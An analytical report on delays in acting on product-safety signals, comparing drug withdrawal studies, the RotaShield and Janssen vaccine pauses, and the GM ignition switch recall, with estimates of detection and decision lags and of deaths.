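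The same check on the time from first report to withdrawal is inconclusive. Without the slowest quarter of the earlier group, that group's median could be anywhere from 1 to 5 years, and the later group's median is 2 years. The figures for drugs launched after 1990 are too incomplete to support either conclusion.

The 2015 study has the same weakness, so its finding that deaths came to light sooner is partly a result of this bias. Its finding that decisions did not speed up is more reliable, because the bias would have made recent decisions look faster. Even so, 81 drugs are too few to rule out a modest improvement.

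European regulators record when they open a formal review, which makes part of the decision lag easier to measure. The EU changed its laws in 2012, partly to speed up decisions. *Investigation assessing the publicly available evidence supporting postmarketing withdrawals, revocations and suspensions* (Lane, Lynn and Shakir, 2018) covers 18 products that European regulators withdrew or suspended for safety reasons after the change, up to the end of 2016. The median time from opening a review to the decision was 204.5 days. A cholesterol medicine combining nicotinic acid and laropiprant took 93 days, while the antifungal ketoconazole, which can damage the liver, took 756. Reviews became slightly shorter over the period, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

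If a formal review typically takes seven months, most of a delay lasting several years would pass before a regulator opens one. Lane and colleagues did not measure that earlier period, and their sample was small.

In one study, the withdrawn products had been on sale for a median of 36.5 years, and one had been in use for 84. Medians in the earlier studies it lists range from 4 years, in a British study of new substances withdrawn between 1972 and 1994, to 33 years, in a French study of withdrawals between 1998 and 2004. These medians depend more on whether a study counts old drugs than on how quickly regulators act.

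*Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (2025) covers cancer treatments that the FDA approved on early evidence of benefit. For uses of these drugs that were later withdrawn, the median time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. If the periods refer to the date of approval, as seems likely, uses from the later period could have lasted only about ten years at most before withdrawal, which could lower their median. The programme's follow-up studies are also meant to confirm that a drug works, so withdrawals may reflect lack of benefit, and the trend is weak evidence about how fast regulators respond to harm.

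### Steps short of withdrawal

Withdrawal is the last of several steps open to a regulator, and Onakpoya and colleagues list most of the others. Depending on the country and the case, a regulator can:

- have the maker add the reaction to the side effects on the label;
- require a warning or, in the United States, a boxed warning, the strongest kind the FDA uses;
- add a contraindication, which tells doctors not to give the drug to certain patients;
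- have the maker write to doctors about the risk;
- change the safety studies or the risk-management plan attached to the licence;
- suspend the licence while more evidence comes in;
- revoke the licence.

A contraindication takes the patients in most danger off the drug. A general warning reduces harm only if doctors prescribe less or monitor patients better. A suspension stops nearly all use, but regulators can lift it if the evidence turns out to be favorable. Regulators can take several of these steps at once, and the maker can take many of them without an order.

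Safety warnings are far more common than withdrawals. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It found 61 new boxed warnings, 59 public safety communications and 3 withdrawals for safety, which together affected 71 of the drugs (32%). The three withdrawn drugs were the arthritis drug Bextra, the bowel drug Zelnorm and the psoriasis drug Raptiva, according to Drug Discovery & Development's *One in three drugs found to pose safety risks post FDA approval*.

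The median time from approval to a drug's first safety action was 4.2 years. Safety actions were about twice as frequent for drugs the FDA had approved on early evidence or close to its review deadline. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety actions as the rest, so a fast review was not in itself a warning sign, despite the deadline result.

European figures are similar. *Regulatory review time and post market safety events for novel medicines* found safety actions, including five withdrawals, for 49 of 161 medicines that the EU's regulator approved in the same decade. In Canada, *How safe are new drugs?* counted 22 withdrawals, 19 of them for safety, among 528 new substances. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) found only one safety withdrawal among 498 medicines that the EU approved from 2011 to 2023, though many of those medicines had been on sale for only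 a few years.

Serious harms can keep appearing for decades. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites an older estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of a boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings in that older study came within the first seven years. Once a harm is public, a warning can follow quickly. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* examined a small group of severe reactions that doctors first described in journals a median of 7.5 years after approval. In six cases the new warning came in the same year as the first published description, and in four it came the year after. For these drugs, publication took much longer than the label change that followed, although the maker or the FDA may have known of the reaction earlier.

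Withdrawal often follows a series of milder steps. According to *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*, a third of the alerts led to restrictions on a medicine's use. Only about 5–7% of medicines with alerts are withdrawn, usually after several alerts.

A study that counts only the years to withdrawal misses any harm prevented by earlier steps such as warnings. Suppose a drug has a constant number of users and leaves the market four years after the first reported death. If nothing changes in the meantime, its users suffer four years' worth of harm. If a warning after one year cuts use by 80%, they suffer 1.6 years' worth (1 + 3 × 0.2). The Oxford data would show the same four-year lag in both cases, because Onakpoya and colleagues had no information on what regulators did before each withdrawal.

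The effect of warnings varies widely. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone left the European market, while regulators in the United States, Canada and Australia kept it on sale under restrictions that, according to Rawson, severely limited its use. Rofecoxib's new label in 2002 had much less effect. Another diabetes drug, troglitazone, left the British market because of deaths from liver damage, while the United States kept it on sale with a label requiring more liver monitoring. It later left the American market too.

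Some patients die of harms that a drug's label already describes. *What is FDA's authority to revoke an approval*, by the consultancy Prometrika, describes the case of Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. The FDA approved it in June 2023 and widened the approval a year later. Its label warned of acute serious liver injury, but by July 2025 two patients had died of liver injury.

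Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators suspend drugs more readily. After a report of a death, a regulator could suspend the drug temporarily, ask other countries for similar reports and then decide what to do. Their precedent is natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug that left the market after deaths and returned with safeguards because its benefits outweighed its risks. Suspension would shorten how long patients take a drug whose safety is in doubt. But it would also interrupt everyone's treatment when the drug had not caused the death, and drugs for very sick people produce many such reports. The proposal is more convincing for a painkiller with many substitutes than for a drug that patients cannot replace.

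### What lists of withdrawn drugs leave out

Studies of withdrawal delays include only drugs that left the market. This creates selection bias, because they omit dangerous drugs that nobody has withdrawn, which have the longest decision lags. Onakpoya and colleagues acknowledge that some medicines, especially psychiatric ones, have reportedly caused deaths and are still on sale. They could not tell whether regulators had judged that the benefits outweighed the harms or had failed to act.

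Counting drugs that stayed on sale despite equally strong evidence against them could change the results considerably. If 40 such drugs launched after 1950 were added to the 81 in the study, and all 40 had stayed on sale for more than two years since the first reported death, the share withdrawn within a year would fall from 38% to 26%. The share with a delay of more than two years would rise from 47% to 64%.

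A better study would begin with every drug that had a signal and follow each one until a regulator acted or the study ended. Downing and colleagues did something similar, but they followed drugs from the date of approval and included those that never had a problem. This let them estimate that 31% of new drugs have a safety action within ten years. In another study, which the Oxford team cites, researchers looked for later research on 63 suspected drug reactions that doctors had described in five medical journals in 1997. They found no further detailed evaluation for 52 of the 63, and controlled studies supported the suspicion in only three cases. On that evidence, many signals are never investigated in detail, and a list of withdrawals cannot show how many of them were real.

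A reported death is also weak evidence that the drug was responsible. Doxylamine, which many women took for nausea in pregnancy, left the American market in 1983 after lawsuits claimed that it caused birth defects. Bindel and Seifert report that research later disproved the link, and the drug returned in 2013. In other cases, events after a withdrawal confirmed the suspicion. Asthma deaths in New Zealand, for example, fell markedly after the inhaled drug fenoterol left the market.

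The length of a delay can mislead even when the cause of death is certain. The longest gap between a first reported death and a withdrawal in the Oxford study is 56 years, for phenobarbital. Someone died of phenobarbital poisoning in 1929, and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1985. But doctors have long known that a barbiturate overdose can kill, and many still prescribe phenobarbital for epilepsy. For most of those years, regulators were accepting a known risk rather than being slow to discover or act on one.

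Other errors make delays look shorter than they were. The Oxford team dated each case from the first reported death and assumed that little time had passed since the first actual death, but its own examples give reason to doubt this. A maker of the drug dithiazanine iodide knew of eight deaths, but journals had published only two of them, and the other six appeared in a company brochure. The recorded reason for a withdrawal can also be unreliable. European regulators withdrew the antidepressant nefazodone because it damaged the liver, but its manufacturer said it had stopped selling the drug for commercial reasons. If only the company's explanation had survived, the study would have left the drug out.

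In the American data, too, the official record doesn't always show who removed a drug or why. Bindel and Seifert classify 88 of their 166 drugs as discontinued by the manufacturer and 78 as withdrawn by the FDA, and they say the manufacturers' reasons were often mixed or unstated. Their classification also contains mistakes, such as describing rofecoxib as banned by the FDA when Merck withdrew it.

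Counts of withdrawals don't show which kinds of drug are the most dangerous. Bindel and Seifert found 13 withdrawn or discontinued painkillers of the type that includes ibuprofen and rofecoxib, but only 10 drugs from the whole group that includes cancer chemotherapy. The painkillers are less toxic, but millions of people take them, so rare harms show up, and patients can easily switch to another. A regulator will accept a much higher risk from a cancer drug when the alternative is to leave the cancer untreated.

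## Two vaccines stopped early, RotaShield and Janssen

American health agencies stopped two vaccines far sooner than companies and regulators withdrew most of those drugs. In July 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told doctors to stop giving RotaShield, an infant vaccine that had been on the market for ten and a half months. The agency had 15 reports of harm. In April 2021 the CDC and the FDA paused the COVID-19 vaccine from Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company, 45 days after its authorisation. They had six reports of harm.

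### Fifteen reports about RotaShield

RotaShield, made by the American company Wyeth, protected against rotavirus, the most common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published in July 1999, the virus put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed about 20. Worldwide it killed about 600,000 children under five a year. The FDA licensed the vaccine on 31 August 1998.

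The injury was intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next and blocks it. Trials before licensing found 5 cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 among 4,633 others, a difference that chance could easily produce. The package insert still listed intussusception as a possible reaction, and a federal advisory committee asked for monitoring. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) also had a search term for it. VAERS, which the CDC and the FDA run together, relies on spontaneous reports, as the FDA's older monitoring of drugs did.

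Between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999, VAERS received 10 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, compared with four for all other vaccines in the previous eight years (CDC, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*). Most of the infants fell ill after their first dose and within a week of a dose. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* describes a case-control study that researchers began on 27 May, after the ninth report. By early July there were 15 reports, and on 16 July the CDC recommended suspending the vaccine.

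The 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield were not obviously more than chance would produce. Before the vaccine was introduced, 51 per 100,000 infants in New York went to hospital with intussusception each year, or about 1 per 100,000 each week. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, so about 15 infants would have fallen ill within a week of a dose by coincidence. VAERS had received reports of 12 such cases.

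The CDC acted anyway because doctors report only some of the cases they see (about half here, by a later estimate) and because two other sources also suggested a higher rate after vaccination. In Kaiser Permanente's records from northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, though the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, the rate in that week was nearly six times New York's usual rate. Postponing vaccination would also do little harm, since the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country and better data would arrive before it.

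The larger studies confirmed the suspicion. The case-control study compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who had not, and found the risk 37 times as high three to seven days after a first dose (confidence interval 12.6 to 110.1). A study of 463,277 children in managed care found it 30 times as high. Estimates of the excess risk ranged from 1 case in 5,000 vaccinated infants to 1 in 11,000. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

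If the signal dates from 27 May, when the case-control study began, the detection lag was just under nine months and the decision lag was 50 days. The five cases against one in the trials justified little more than monitoring, so they are a weak reason to date the signal from before the vaccine went on sale, which would make the whole ten and a half months a decision lag. The remedy lag was close to zero. A vaccine can't be removed once given, but the extra risk fades within weeks, and the CDC knew of no cases linked to the vaccine in infants who received it after 16 July.

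About a million American children had received RotaShield, according to HealthDay's *Rotavirus Vaccine Danger Questioned* (2001). At 1 extra case of intussusception per 10,000 children, that is roughly 100 extra cases, or 90 to 200 across the range of estimates. If doctors had kept giving the vaccine at the same pace for another 51 months, the time Merck took to withdraw rofecoxib after VIGOR, there would have been about 500 more.

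Some researchers doubted that RotaShield had caused any extra cases of intussusception. HealthDay reported a government study in which hospital admissions for the condition fell slightly during the months the vaccine was in use. The hospital totals are weak evidence either way, because 100 extra cases would be hard to see among the roughly 2,000 a year that New York's rate implies for the whole country. According to Genome Biology (2004), the epidemiologist Lone Simonsen suggested that RotaShield had only brought forward cases in infants who would have had the condition anyway. If so, vaccinated infants should later have had fewer cases than others, but the CDC found that the two groups had equal risk from three weeks after vaccination.

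### Six reports about Janssen

The FDA authorised the Janssen vaccine for emergency use on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, Schuchat and Marks (2021) announced a pause in its use in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a clot in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low platelet count, 6 to 13 days after vaccination. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses by then, so the known rate was below one case per million. Schuchat and Marks gave as a reason for stopping at so low a rate the need to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, might be dangerous in these patients.

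Publicity brought in more reports about the Janssen vaccine, as it had with RotaShield, for which VAERS reports rose from 15 in early July to 112 by the end of the year. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, counted 15 confirmed cases among 7.98 million doses by 21 April. Three of the patients had died. Thirteen were women aged 18 to 49, which gave that group a rate of 7 cases per million doses.

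The pause lasted ten days. On 23 April the advisory committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, and the FDA added a warning about clots. The four members who voted against wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women. The committee had estimates of the effects of a million doses over one month, compared with leaving the same people unvaccinated.

| Group | COVID-19 hospital stays prevented | COVID-19 deaths prevented | Clotting cases expected |
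|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–49 | 297 | 6 | 7 |
| Women 50 and over | 2,454 | 394 | 1 |
| Men 18–49 | 272 | 6 | 1 |
| Men 50 and over | 2,821 | 471 | 0 |

The Janssen vaccine's benefits clearly outweighed its risks for older people, but the balance was closer for younger women. Comparing vaccination with no vaccination overstates the case for giving it to younger women, because most of them could get the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines, after which nobody had reported this kind of brain clot. The committee considered an age limit but chose a warning, partly because local programmes were using the single-dose vaccine for people they might not reach twice, such as homeless and housebound people.

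With Janssen, detection and decision together took 45 days, less than the decision alone took with RotaShield. Evidence from Europe helped the agencies. Doctors there had already described the same syndrome after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way, and several countries had paused that vaccine in March.

### Why the signals came so quickly

Both injuries occurred soon after a recorded dose, so a few cases were informative. RotaShield's excess risk of 1 in 10,000 was about ten times an infant's usual weekly risk of intussusception. If the same extra cases had been spread over the first year of life, they would have raised the usual risk for that year, 51 per 100,000, by about a fifth. Doctors would have had as little reason to suspect the vaccine as they had to blame rofecoxib for heart attacks.

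Dose counts also helped. Wyeth knew how many doses it had distributed, so the CDC could estimate how many cases to expect by coincidence. For Janssen, the count showed at once that the injury was very rare. The recipients were mostly healthy, so a serious illness a week after vaccination was unlikely to be mistaken for part of an existing condition.

VAERS provided the alert in both cases, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show that a vaccine caused an injury. The CDC considered RotaShield an unusually easy case. The old oral polio vaccine paralysed about one child per 750,000 to 1.2 million doses, a rate much harder to detect, and an illness that develops slowly is even harder to link to a vaccine. *Distributed Kaplan-Meier Analysis via the Influence Function* (2025), a statistics paper, argues that timely figures on how often the clots occurred could have shortened the Janssen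 pause or made it unnecessary. Better records would have established the rate sooner, but the agencies would still have had to tell doctors about heparin.

### What withdrawing RotaShield cost

Even in the United States, withdrawing RotaShield probably did not reduce the number of infants in hospital. If all of the roughly 4 million babies born in a year had received it, it would have caused about 400 extra bowel obstructions, at 1 case in 10,000. It would also have prevented 35,000 to 45,000 hospital stays if it prevented 70 to 90% of severe rotavirus disease, as in the trials. But rotavirus killed few American children, and parents may reasonably expect more of a vaccine given to a healthy child than of a treatment for the sick. The CDC also worried about falling confidence in vaccines.

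The case for the vaccine was much stronger in poor countries. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, point out that rotavirus was killing about 500,000 children a year in Africa and Asia, and that a vaccine might have prevented most of those deaths. Vaccinating 100 million infants a year would cause about 10,000 extra bowel obstructions. If a quarter of those infants died for lack of surgery, there would be 2,500 deaths. A vaccine that prevented only a tenth of the rotavirus deaths would save 50,000 children.

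EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, records that the EU authorised RotaShield in May 1999 and that the company also gave up its licence there in November 2000. Two replacement vaccines reached the market in 2006. *The Rotavirus Vaccine Landscape, an Update* describes the gap as "seven years and several million deaths".

That phrase covers every rotavirus death in the period, and RotaShield could have prevented only some of them. Wyeth had tested the vaccine in more than 2,000 Venezuelan children, with good results, but MIT Technology Review reported that the company had applied for a licence in Europe and not yet in Venezuela. The magazine also reported that some health ministers at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2000 were reluctant to use RotaShield even after seeing the evidence. The American decision may have contributed to their reluctance. New vaccines spread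 slowly anyway. In 2018, twelve years after the replacements went on sale, 97 countries used one or both of them in their national programmes.

These replies reduce the estimated harm from the delay but don't eliminate it. At 500,000 deaths a year, rotavirus killed about 3.5 million children in those seven years. If RotaShield had prevented just 1% of these deaths, it would have saved 35,000 children, while the bowel injury would have killed a few hundred at worst. The delay's one benefit was better testing. According to *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants*, each replacement went through trials with more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk as large as RotaShield's. The trials still missed a smaller risk, which *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024* puts at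 1 to 2 extra cases per 100,000 infants. The vaccines have stayed in use.

### What the Janssen pause did to vaccination

The pause directly prevented very little harm. Doctors had been giving about 150,000 doses a day, so ten days without the vaccine meant about 1.5 million fewer doses. At the rate seen by 21 April, those doses would have caused about three clotting cases and probably no more than one death. Any sizeable loss of confidence in vaccines would have caused more deaths than the pause prevented.

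The highest estimate of that loss comes from a Stanford undergraduate thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022). Kohler used a model of how new technologies spread to predict vaccinations without the pause, then compared the prediction with actual vaccinations. Kohler estimated that the pause cut first doses by 1.2 million a week, and that by mid-June it had left 11 million fewer Americans vaccinated and caused up to 500 more COVID-19 deaths. The drop in vaccinations affected every manufacturer's vaccine.

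The estimate depends on how fast vaccination would have slowed without the pause, and it was probably about to slow because more than half of American adults had already had a dose and the keenest had gone first. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021) explained the slowdown this way and reported no harm to attitudes in a national poll. Hsieh, Rak and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy*, found no significant change in the trend of hesitancy in Census Bureau surveys, although people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety. Their data ended on 26 April, three days after the pause did, so they could not have detected an effect that took longer to appear.

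Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022) followed opinion for longer, until 13 May, in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*. Among unvaccinated people, the share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 during it, then levelled off. They concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. But that share rises whenever willing people get vaccinated and leave the group, so the levelling off could also have happened because fewer of them were getting vaccinated, as Kohler claims.

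Unvaccinated people's reactions to the pause depended heavily on whether they trusted the CDC. After reading about it, 64% of those who distrusted the agency said they were less willing to have a Pfizer or Moderna vaccine, compared with 22% of those who trusted it. Another 44% of those who trusted it said they were more willing.

Europe is a better test, because some countries paused AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021 and others did not. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared how vaccination changed in the two groups. The difference was under 1% and not statistically significant, according to *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, a PLOS Blogs review of 12 studies. A large effect like Kohler's is therefore unlikely, though the European study covered a different vaccine and population.

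Unlike most of these places, South Africa had no other vaccine to offer. It had set AstraZeneca's vaccine aside in February over doubts that it worked against the local variant, and was giving Janssen's to health workers when it followed the American pause. Vaccination stopped for two weeks, according to PLOS Blogs, while the country's third wave of infections was beginning.

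## The General Motors ignition switch, 2001–2014

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began to recall small cars whose engines could shut off while being driven. The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars worldwide, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. GM had sold cars with the faulty ignition switch since 2002 and opened its first inquiry into the problem in November 2004. It began the recall more than nine years after opening that inquiry, whereas the CDC stopped the use of RotaShield 50 days after researchers began a formal study of it.

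Two documents explain most of what happened in those years. The first is Valukas (2014), *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, by Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to find out why the recall took so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. The second is a 2015 agreement, filed with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), in which prosecutors deferred charges against GM for three years. In return, GM forfeited $900 million and admitted to a detailed statement of facts.

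Neither document is fully independent. Valukas and his law firm also represented GM in the 2015 agreement, and GM had to accept that agreement's wording. But a company has little reason to make damaging admissions unless they are true, and the two accounts agree on the main events.

### How the switch failed

The key in these cars turned between Off, Accessory and Run, and a spring inside the switch pressed a small plunger into a notch to hold the key in place. GM's specification required a turning force of at least 15 newton centimetres to move the key from Run to Accessory, roughly what a half-kilogram weight exerts when hung 3 cm from the centre of the lock. The plunger was too short to provide that much resistance.

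A knock from the driver's knee could therefore turn the key, and heavy key rings made this more likely. The ring hung from a slot in the head of the key and could slide to the slot's end, where its weight had more leverage.

When the key slipped, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The computer that fires the airbags also shut down. The fault could therefore make a crash more likely and leave the driver less protected in it.

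### What GM knew by 2006

GM's engineers knew before the first sale that the switch was too weak. The supplier, Delphi, tested early versions in 2001 and 2002, and they repeatedly failed to meet the specification. In January 2002 every set of samples failed, according to Fortune (2014). Delphi warned that a stronger switch could strain other components, delay production and raise costs. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer in charge of the part, replied that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told Delphi to proceed. The Ion went on sale with the switch later that year, and the Cobalt followed in 2004.

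Customers, and GM employees who drove early cars, soon reported that their engines had stopped while they were driving. In November 2004 GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries into changing the parts in new cars. Engineers considered a stronger switch and a key with a round hole instead of a slot. The new key would have cost less than a dollar a car. They closed the inquiry in March 2005 without making either change, partly because they judged that neither was "an acceptable business case".

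In June 2005 two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and found they could turn it off with a knee. GM then publicly acknowledged that this could happen in rare cases, advised drivers to take unnecessary items off their key rings, and told a newspaper it did not consider the fault a safety problem.

Valukas told the Senate (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014) that the engineers weighed costs because they did not know the airbags would fail. Comparing costs would have been reasonable if the fault had been only an inconvenience, as they believed.

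An engine that stops in traffic is dangerous even when the airbags work. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance thought so at the time because drivers would lose power steering and power brakes, and he wanted a remedy regardless of cost. The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, notes in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) that GM lost a court case in 1976 over a fuel-system fault that made cars stall. The group counts more than 300 safety recalls for stalling. In March 2010 GM recalled the Cobalt for an unrelated loss of power steering and accepted that this loss was a safety defect on its own. The ignition switch could cause the same loss and also stop the engine.

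In February 2005, GM sent dealers a notice that mentioned stalling, but the service bulletin that replaced it omitted the word. A senior manager had ordered the omission to avoid attention from GM's regulator, NHTSA, which he knew was sensitive to stalling. The bulletin told dealers to offer a small insert that turned the key's slot into a hole, but only to customers who complained. About 430 customers received one between 2005 and 2014, or roughly one for every 6,000 cars in the eventual recall.

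In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a switch with a longer plunger for new cars. It went into production after late June, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. The number of faulty cars stopped growing within months, but GM did nothing for the people who already owned one. DeGiorgio also kept the old part number, contrary to GM's usual practice, so anyone comparing the parts lists of older and newer cars would conclude that they had the same switch.

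### When GM connected the switch to the airbags

The first deaths GM later linked to the fault occurred in 2004, in Ions whose airbags had not deployed. The Ion's airbag computer could record nothing after the power failed, so investigators learned little from it. The Cobalt's computer stored the ignition position. After a 16-year-old driver died in a Cobalt in Maryland in July 2005, the stored data showed that the key had been in the Accessory position.

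These records made the defect much easier to find than the harm from rofecoxib, because investigators had a cause to check when a Cobalt crashed with its ignition off and its airbags had not deployed.

People outside GM were the first to connect the ignition switch to the airbag failures. Two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006, and in February 2007 a police report attributed the failure of the airbags to the position of the ignition switch. Investigators from Indiana University suggested the same explanation in April, citing GM's own service bulletin about the switch.

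GM's staff had the evidence but did not connect it. By 2001 some employees understood that the airbag computer would lose power when the ignition was off, but the engineers who reviewed the stalling complaints did not take this into account. In 2007 GM assigned an engineer to track Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had failed, and managers briefly discussed the problem in the first stage of the company's recall process but did not follow it up. In May 2009 the computer's supplier told GM that loss of power was one of two possible explanations for a fatal crash.

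The company's lawyers, who were handling claims from the crashes, pushed for an investigation. In July 2011 they met with the group responsible for investigating cars already on the road, and the group assigned an investigator. He had made little progress by March 2012. Later that month, engineers examining a Cobalt in a salvage yard noticed how easily its key turned, and they bought scales for weighing fish from a tackle shop to measure the force. On 22 May they repeated the tests with better equipment and found that in most of the cars they tested from model years 2003 to 2007, the key turned with less force than the specification required.

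### Twenty months from proof to recall

GM could have recalled the cars at that point. Instead, managers met infrequently for more than a year to choose an affordable remedy, ensure a supply of parts and work out why newer cars were unaffected. DeGiorgio told the investigator that he had made no relevant change to the switch.

A lawyer for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt in Georgia uncovered the change to the switch. Questioning DeGiorgio under oath in April 2013, the lawyer showed him X-rays of an early switch and a later one with a visibly longer plunger. DeGiorgio still denied knowing of any change, but he took two switches apart the next day and saw the difference. At a House hearing, the chairman observed that GM had not made this comparison in more than seven years of investigation (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016).

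GM still waited to order a recall. It hired an outside expert, who confirmed the difference by July. In August it settled the Georgia case for $5 million, and in October it received the supplier's paperwork on the redesign. The switch entered the formal recall process on 5 November, and the vice-presidents who decided on recalls approved one on 31 January 2014. GM had told NHTSA on 7 November that this stage took an average of 13 days in 2012, but it took 87 days for the switch.

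In December the manager in charge of the recall had argued against announcing it before GM could repair the cars. She had a point, because owners who hear that their car is dangerous but cannot get it fixed may have no good choice. But owners could have reduced the risk immediately by taking everything but the ignition key off their key rings, as GM's statement had advised in 2005. GM could have repeated that advice while it ordered parts, this time mentioning the airbags.

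One victim of the delay was a 23-year-old man who died in Quebec in June 2013 when the airbag in his 2007 Cobalt failed to deploy. The ignition was recorded in the Accessory position. GM dealers also sold about 800 used cars with the defective switch from spring 2012 to spring 2013, and GM certified that their ignition systems had passed inspection.

Valukas found no cover-up and blamed incompetence and neglect. GM dismissed 15 people. In the 2015 agreement, however, GM admitted that staff kept the problem outside the normal recall process while they prepared their explanation, and that presentations to NHTSA about the process gave a misleading impression. Ignorance of the airbag link explains much of the delay before 2012, but not the further months of delay after that.

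### The length of each delay

The dates of the release and the recall decision are clear, so the lengths of the detection and decision lags depend on the date chosen for the signal. The table gives three possible dates and estimates how much of the cars' time on the road came after each, assuming that GM sold 2.6 million faulty cars at a steady rate over four years from late 2002 and that all of them stayed in use until the recall. That gives a total of about 24 million car-years.

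| Date of the signal | Detection lag | Decision lag | Share of car-years after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2004: GM opens its first inquiry | 2 years | 9 years 2 months | 95% |
| February 2007: police link the switch to the airbags | 4 to 5 years | 7 years | 76% |
| May 2012: GM's tests confirm the weak switches | nearly 10 years | 20 months | 18% |

November 2004 is the best date for detection, because the complaints about stalling already justified an investigation. With that date, the decision lag is more than four times as long as the detection lag. The decision lag is still longer if only the airbag failures count. It is shorter only with the third date, when GM had a nearly complete explanation, but using that date would count years of inaction as detection.

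Some owners scrapped their cars before 2014, so the later shares in the table are slightly too high, but this would not change the result much. Unlike the number of people taking a new drug, the number of faulty cars had stopped growing by early 2007, so each further year of delay added about the same amount of risk. The remedy lag added to the delay, and in June 2014 GM had repaired only 113,000 of the cars, according to Gardner Business Media's *GM Recall Probe Finds "Pattern of Incompetence and Neglect"*.

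### How many people died

Estimates of the number of deaths differ almost tenfold.

| Source | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| GM, early 2014 | 13 | Deaths GM attributed to the switch, among 54 crashes |
| GM, 2015 agreement | 15 | Crashes in which the switch may have stopped the front airbags from deploying |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers, June 2014 | about 60 | Deaths the lawyers attributed to the switch |
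| Compensation fund, 2015 | 124 | Death claims the fund accepted |

GM paid for the fund and hired Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who specialises in compensation, to run it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015), the fund accepted 399 of 4,343 claims, 124 for deaths and 275 for injuries, and paid out $594.5 million.

The fund's count is higher partly because it required less proof. To pay people quickly, its lawyers did no technical evaluations and ignored any fault by the driver, according to Autoblog (2015). In 61% of the accepted claims there was another possible factor, such as drink-driving or an unfastened seat belt. Some of those victims would probably have died even with a non-defective switch.

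GM's count is also too narrow because it covers only crashes in which the front airbags failed. A driver who suddenly loses power steering may crash and die even if the airbags work, as the Georgia family argued about their own case. GM also started from the crashes it already knew about, while the fund invited claims from anyone. In September 2014 a GM spokesman told Fortune (2014) that the company would accept the fund's decisions as the final number. A year later, after the fund had accepted 124 deaths, the agreement with prosecutors still gave 15 as the number of deaths GM had acknowledged.

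The fund's count of 124 deaths is not an upper limit either, because some families may never have filed claims. The most defensible estimate is that the switch contributed to between a dozen and a hundred or so deaths. The Center for Auto Safety cites 2,004 reports of death and injury that GM sent to NHTSA about the recalled models up to 2013, but those reports include crashes with other causes, so the figure does not measure the harm from the switch.

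Even 124 deaths over 24 million car-years would be only about five a year per million cars, while more than 100 people a year died on American roads per million vehicles in the same period. Ordinary crash statistics could hardly have revealed an increase that small, so finding the defect depended on examining individual crashes.

### What NHTSA had in hand

By 2007 NHTSA had enough evidence from individual crashes to investigate. It had the police report on the Wisconsin crash and a study of the crash, done for the agency by Indiana University, that identified the cause. That spring, its staff told GM they were worried about the number of Cobalts and Ions whose airbags had failed, and asked about the Maryland death. But NHTSA never opened a formal defect investigation.

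In 2014 the Republican majority's staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee found that NHTSA had "ample information" to identify a possible defect as early as 2007 but had not explored the link between the switch and the airbags, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review* (2014). Gardner Business Media's *NHTSA Botched Data Showing GM Ignition Switch Flaw* reported that the agency also failed to act on several internal recommendations to investigate.

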